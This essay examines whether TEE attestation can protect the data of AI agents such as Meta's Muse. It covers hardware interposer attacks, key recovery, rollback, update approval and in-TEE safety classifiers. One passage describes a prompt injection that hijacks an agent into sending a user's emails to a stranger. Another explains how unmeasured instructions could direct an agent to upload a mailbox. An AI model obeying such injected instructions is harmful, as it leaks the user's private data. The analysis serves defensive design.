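TEEs were mainly designed to stop attacks by software. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The parts for each attack cost from about $50 to just under $1,000. Between them, the attacks affected TEEs from Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

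WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in the memory encryption. To save time, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way. An attacker who records the memory traffic can spot repeated values and gradually work out secrets, including the key that signs attestation reports. With that key, the attacker can sign a report for a TEE that doesn't exist, and phones may accept it until the manufacturer or vendor blocks the key.

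An attacker needs to open the server and usually needs administrator control too, so a remote hacker can't do this alone. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent such physical attacks, and NVIDIA makes a similar exclusion. The problem remained open in 2026. Trail of Bits warns that AMD's protections don't fully cover advanced physical attacks, and Gloria Z notes that data centres rely on cameras and locked cages to deter their own staff.

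The chip makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries mostly about hackers. It is less reassuring for someone who wants protection from Meta, because Meta's staff can reach the servers. Meta now limits which processors WhatsApp's system trusts and publishes their identities. This blocks an outsider who extracts a key from a chip bought elsewhere, but not an operator who attacks one of its own listed machines.

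Random routing helps limit what an attacker can learn from a compromised server. Apple and Meta send requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's network address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it. Suppose one of 10,000 servers is compromised. A user who sends 20 requests a day would send 7,300 in a year, and the chance that at least one reached the compromised server is 1 − 0.9999^7,300, or about 52%. If one did, the attacker would probably see only one or two isolated requests, far less than the user's whole history.

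A personal agent loses much of this protection. Its memory and files belong to one person, and the vendor has to know which machine is running the agent to connect that person's phone to it. Someone with access to the data centre could go straight to that server and find all the agent's memory and files there.

### Muse's Confidential VM

When Meta launched Muse, it promised to release the Confidential VM, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "later this year". According to SiliconANGLE, each VM will run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and users will manage the keys on their own devices. Meta has been working on the Confidential VM with Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal.

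The Confidential VM doesn't appear to have shipped by 7 December 2026, when Muse launched in the EU. GeekRadar describes the launch-day privacy settings for Muse's "standard secure virtual machine", which let Meta train on a user's interactions by default. Meta still had 24 days to keep its promise. Until the Confidential VM ships, only Meta's policies prevent it from looking inside a user's virtual machine.

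If the product is released, its training setting will be a useful early test. Meta couldn't train on conversations it had no way to read, so if the Confidential VM keeps that setting, users would have reason to ask what data leaves the machine when the setting is on. A reviewer could also change the server software in a test setup and see whether the Muse app refuses to connect.

### What changes when the software is an agent

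WhatsApp's Private Processing has the fairly simple job of summarising messages, returning the summary and discarding everything. An agent has to contact other companies, retain information and have its software updated often, and each of these makes attestation less useful.

#### Sending data outside the TEE

Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs the self-hosted agent OpenClaw inside a TEE at Amazon. The owner can confirm that Amazon is running exactly the software they chose and can't see inside the TEE. But the agent uses Anthropic's Claude as its model, so even when the TEE works as designed, the agent sends its prompts to Anthropic, which can read them.

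The flight request would meet the same problem at several points.

| Where the flight confirmation goes | Who could read it there | What attestation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The user's mailbox | Google | Nothing, since Google already has the original |
| The agent's confidential VM | The software in the VM | Proof of which software that is |
| The model servers | The vendor, unless these are also TEEs | Proof of the software, if the VM checks it before sending |
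| Usage and fault reports | The vendor | A way to confirm which program decides what to send |
| The calendar | The calendar provider and anyone who shares the calendar | Nothing, since the calendar needs the details |

The third row matters most for Muse, because Meta's promise for the new version covers only the VM. If the model ran on ordinary servers, Meta could still read the text of an email there. Meta already runs models inside TEEs for WhatsApp, so it could do the same for Muse, probably at a higher cost.

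#### Keeping a memory

An agent needs to keep its memory for years, in storage that the vendor controls, and somebody has to hold the key.

If the key existed only on the user's phone, an agent that crashed overnight couldn't restart until the phone had checked the new machine's report and released the key again. A user who lost the phone would also lose the agent's memory, unless there was a backup of the key. If Meta kept that backup without further protection, it could decrypt the memory, so whether a user can rely on the promise depends partly on how recovery works.

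Encryption doesn't prove that the stored copy is current, either. Suppose a user deletes a diagnosis from the agent's memory on Tuesday, and the vendor then restores Monday's encrypted file. The file would decrypt correctly, and the diagnosis would be back in the agent's memory. The software can detect this only if it keeps a version number where the vendor can't reset it, such as on the user's phone.

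#### Updating the software

Every update produces a new measurement, and somebody has to decide whether the updated software may have the key. An agent with weekly updates would require 52 of these decisions a year, and very few users could assess even one of the updates.

Turnkey, which sells infrastructure built on TEEs, describes one solution in *Securing TEE Systems*. Its customers' software can hold a key that survives updates. A group of people has to approve each new version, and the old TEE then automatically checks the new one's attestation and hands over the key. How much this protects a user depends on who is in the group. If all the members worked for Meta, Meta could approve a version that copied the user's memory, but it couldn't do so alone if approval required a vote from an outside organisation.

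A mandatory delay would give reviewers time to examine each new version. For example, the phone could refuse any version that had been in the public log for less than a week. But the vendor would then have to wait a week to fix a flaw that attackers were already using, so the system would need an emergency route that was closely monitored.

Agents also change between updates. Sheasha describes Muse as an agent that "builds its own tools, and edits itself", and the measurement doesn't cover anything it writes after start-up. The measurement would also miss the agent's instructions if the server loaded them afterwards, as WhatsApp's system did with its configuration. The vendor could then tell the agent to upload the user's mailbox, and the attestation would still succeed. A sound design would measure the instructions and keep the agent's own programs separate from the components that protect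 the keys. Muse's container already provides this separation on its present VM.

#### Knowing the code isn't knowing the behaviour

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves authorisation, logging and retention to the developer of the application or agent, so NVIDIA's hardware doesn't control any of them.

A reviewer with the source code can answer some of these questions, such as whether the program writes emails to disk. Attestation is attractive for agents mainly because it can turn a promise about the vendor's conduct into a property of a program that outsiders can read.

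Hardware attestation can't verify the model's own decisions. A hash of the model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show how it will respond to a particular email. The hidden instructions in a prompt injection arrive as ordinary data after the machine has started, so they don't change the attested measurement. If they hijacked the agent, it would send the user's emails to a stranger over an encrypted connection, and the machine's attestation report would still be valid.

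### Should vendors be unable to see misuse?

A vendor that can't read its users' data also can't easily see when someone uses its agent to commit fraud or break into computers.

*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* defends that outcome. It points out that once a system copies suspicious conversations to human reviewers, the vendor again has readable text that a court can demand, a thief can steal and an employee can misuse. Users also can't know in advance what will trigger a review, because the classifier's decision may depend on small changes in wording or an unannounced update. A person with a worrying symptom may therefore decide not to ask about it. The essay recommends having the model refuse harmful requests inside the TEE instead, because a refusal there creates no copy outside.

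That argument is stronger for a chatbot than for an agent. The essay accepts that determined people can get around a model's refusals. A chatbot then gives them text, but an agent can also send the emails, fill in the forms and run the programs. A vendor that sees nothing would have trouble connecting a series of harmless-looking requests or investigating an incident. Users could suffer as well. If the same malicious email hijacked a thousand agents, a vendor with some view of their activity might notice the pattern and block the attack, while each user would see at most their own case.

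One compromise is to run the checks inside the TEE. Gloria Z suggests making every request pass through classifiers in the measured software. Anything they flag would go to a second private system that decides what to do. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a similar aim, since it is supposed to give staff only a short warning. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. For instance, a user who wants to contest a ban may have to reveal the messages the system was built to hide.

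How much this reduces privacy depends on what a warning can contain. If it has 16 possible categories and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible warnings, so each carries at most 6 bits of information. That is less than one typed character normally takes up, so a warning couldn't include a sentence from an email. But it could still be damaging if one of the categories were "is organising a union". The public log would therefore need to cover the list of categories and the classifier as well as the program that sends the warnings. The software should also limit how many warnings it can send about one person, since many warnings could add up to a profile.

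For agents, this seems better than either extreme, as long as outsiders can inspect the code that decides what gets out. The essay's objection still partly applies, because a classifier that runs on a language model has no fixed rules a user could read beforehand.

Vendors would also have evidence from outside the TEE. An agent's emails, payments and website visits reach other people, who can complain about a scam and supply the message they received. Meta or OpenAI could then suspend the account without reading the agent's memory. This works badly for harm that nobody outside sees until it is too late, such as help with planning an attack, so the case for checks inside the TEE is strongest for that kind of harm.
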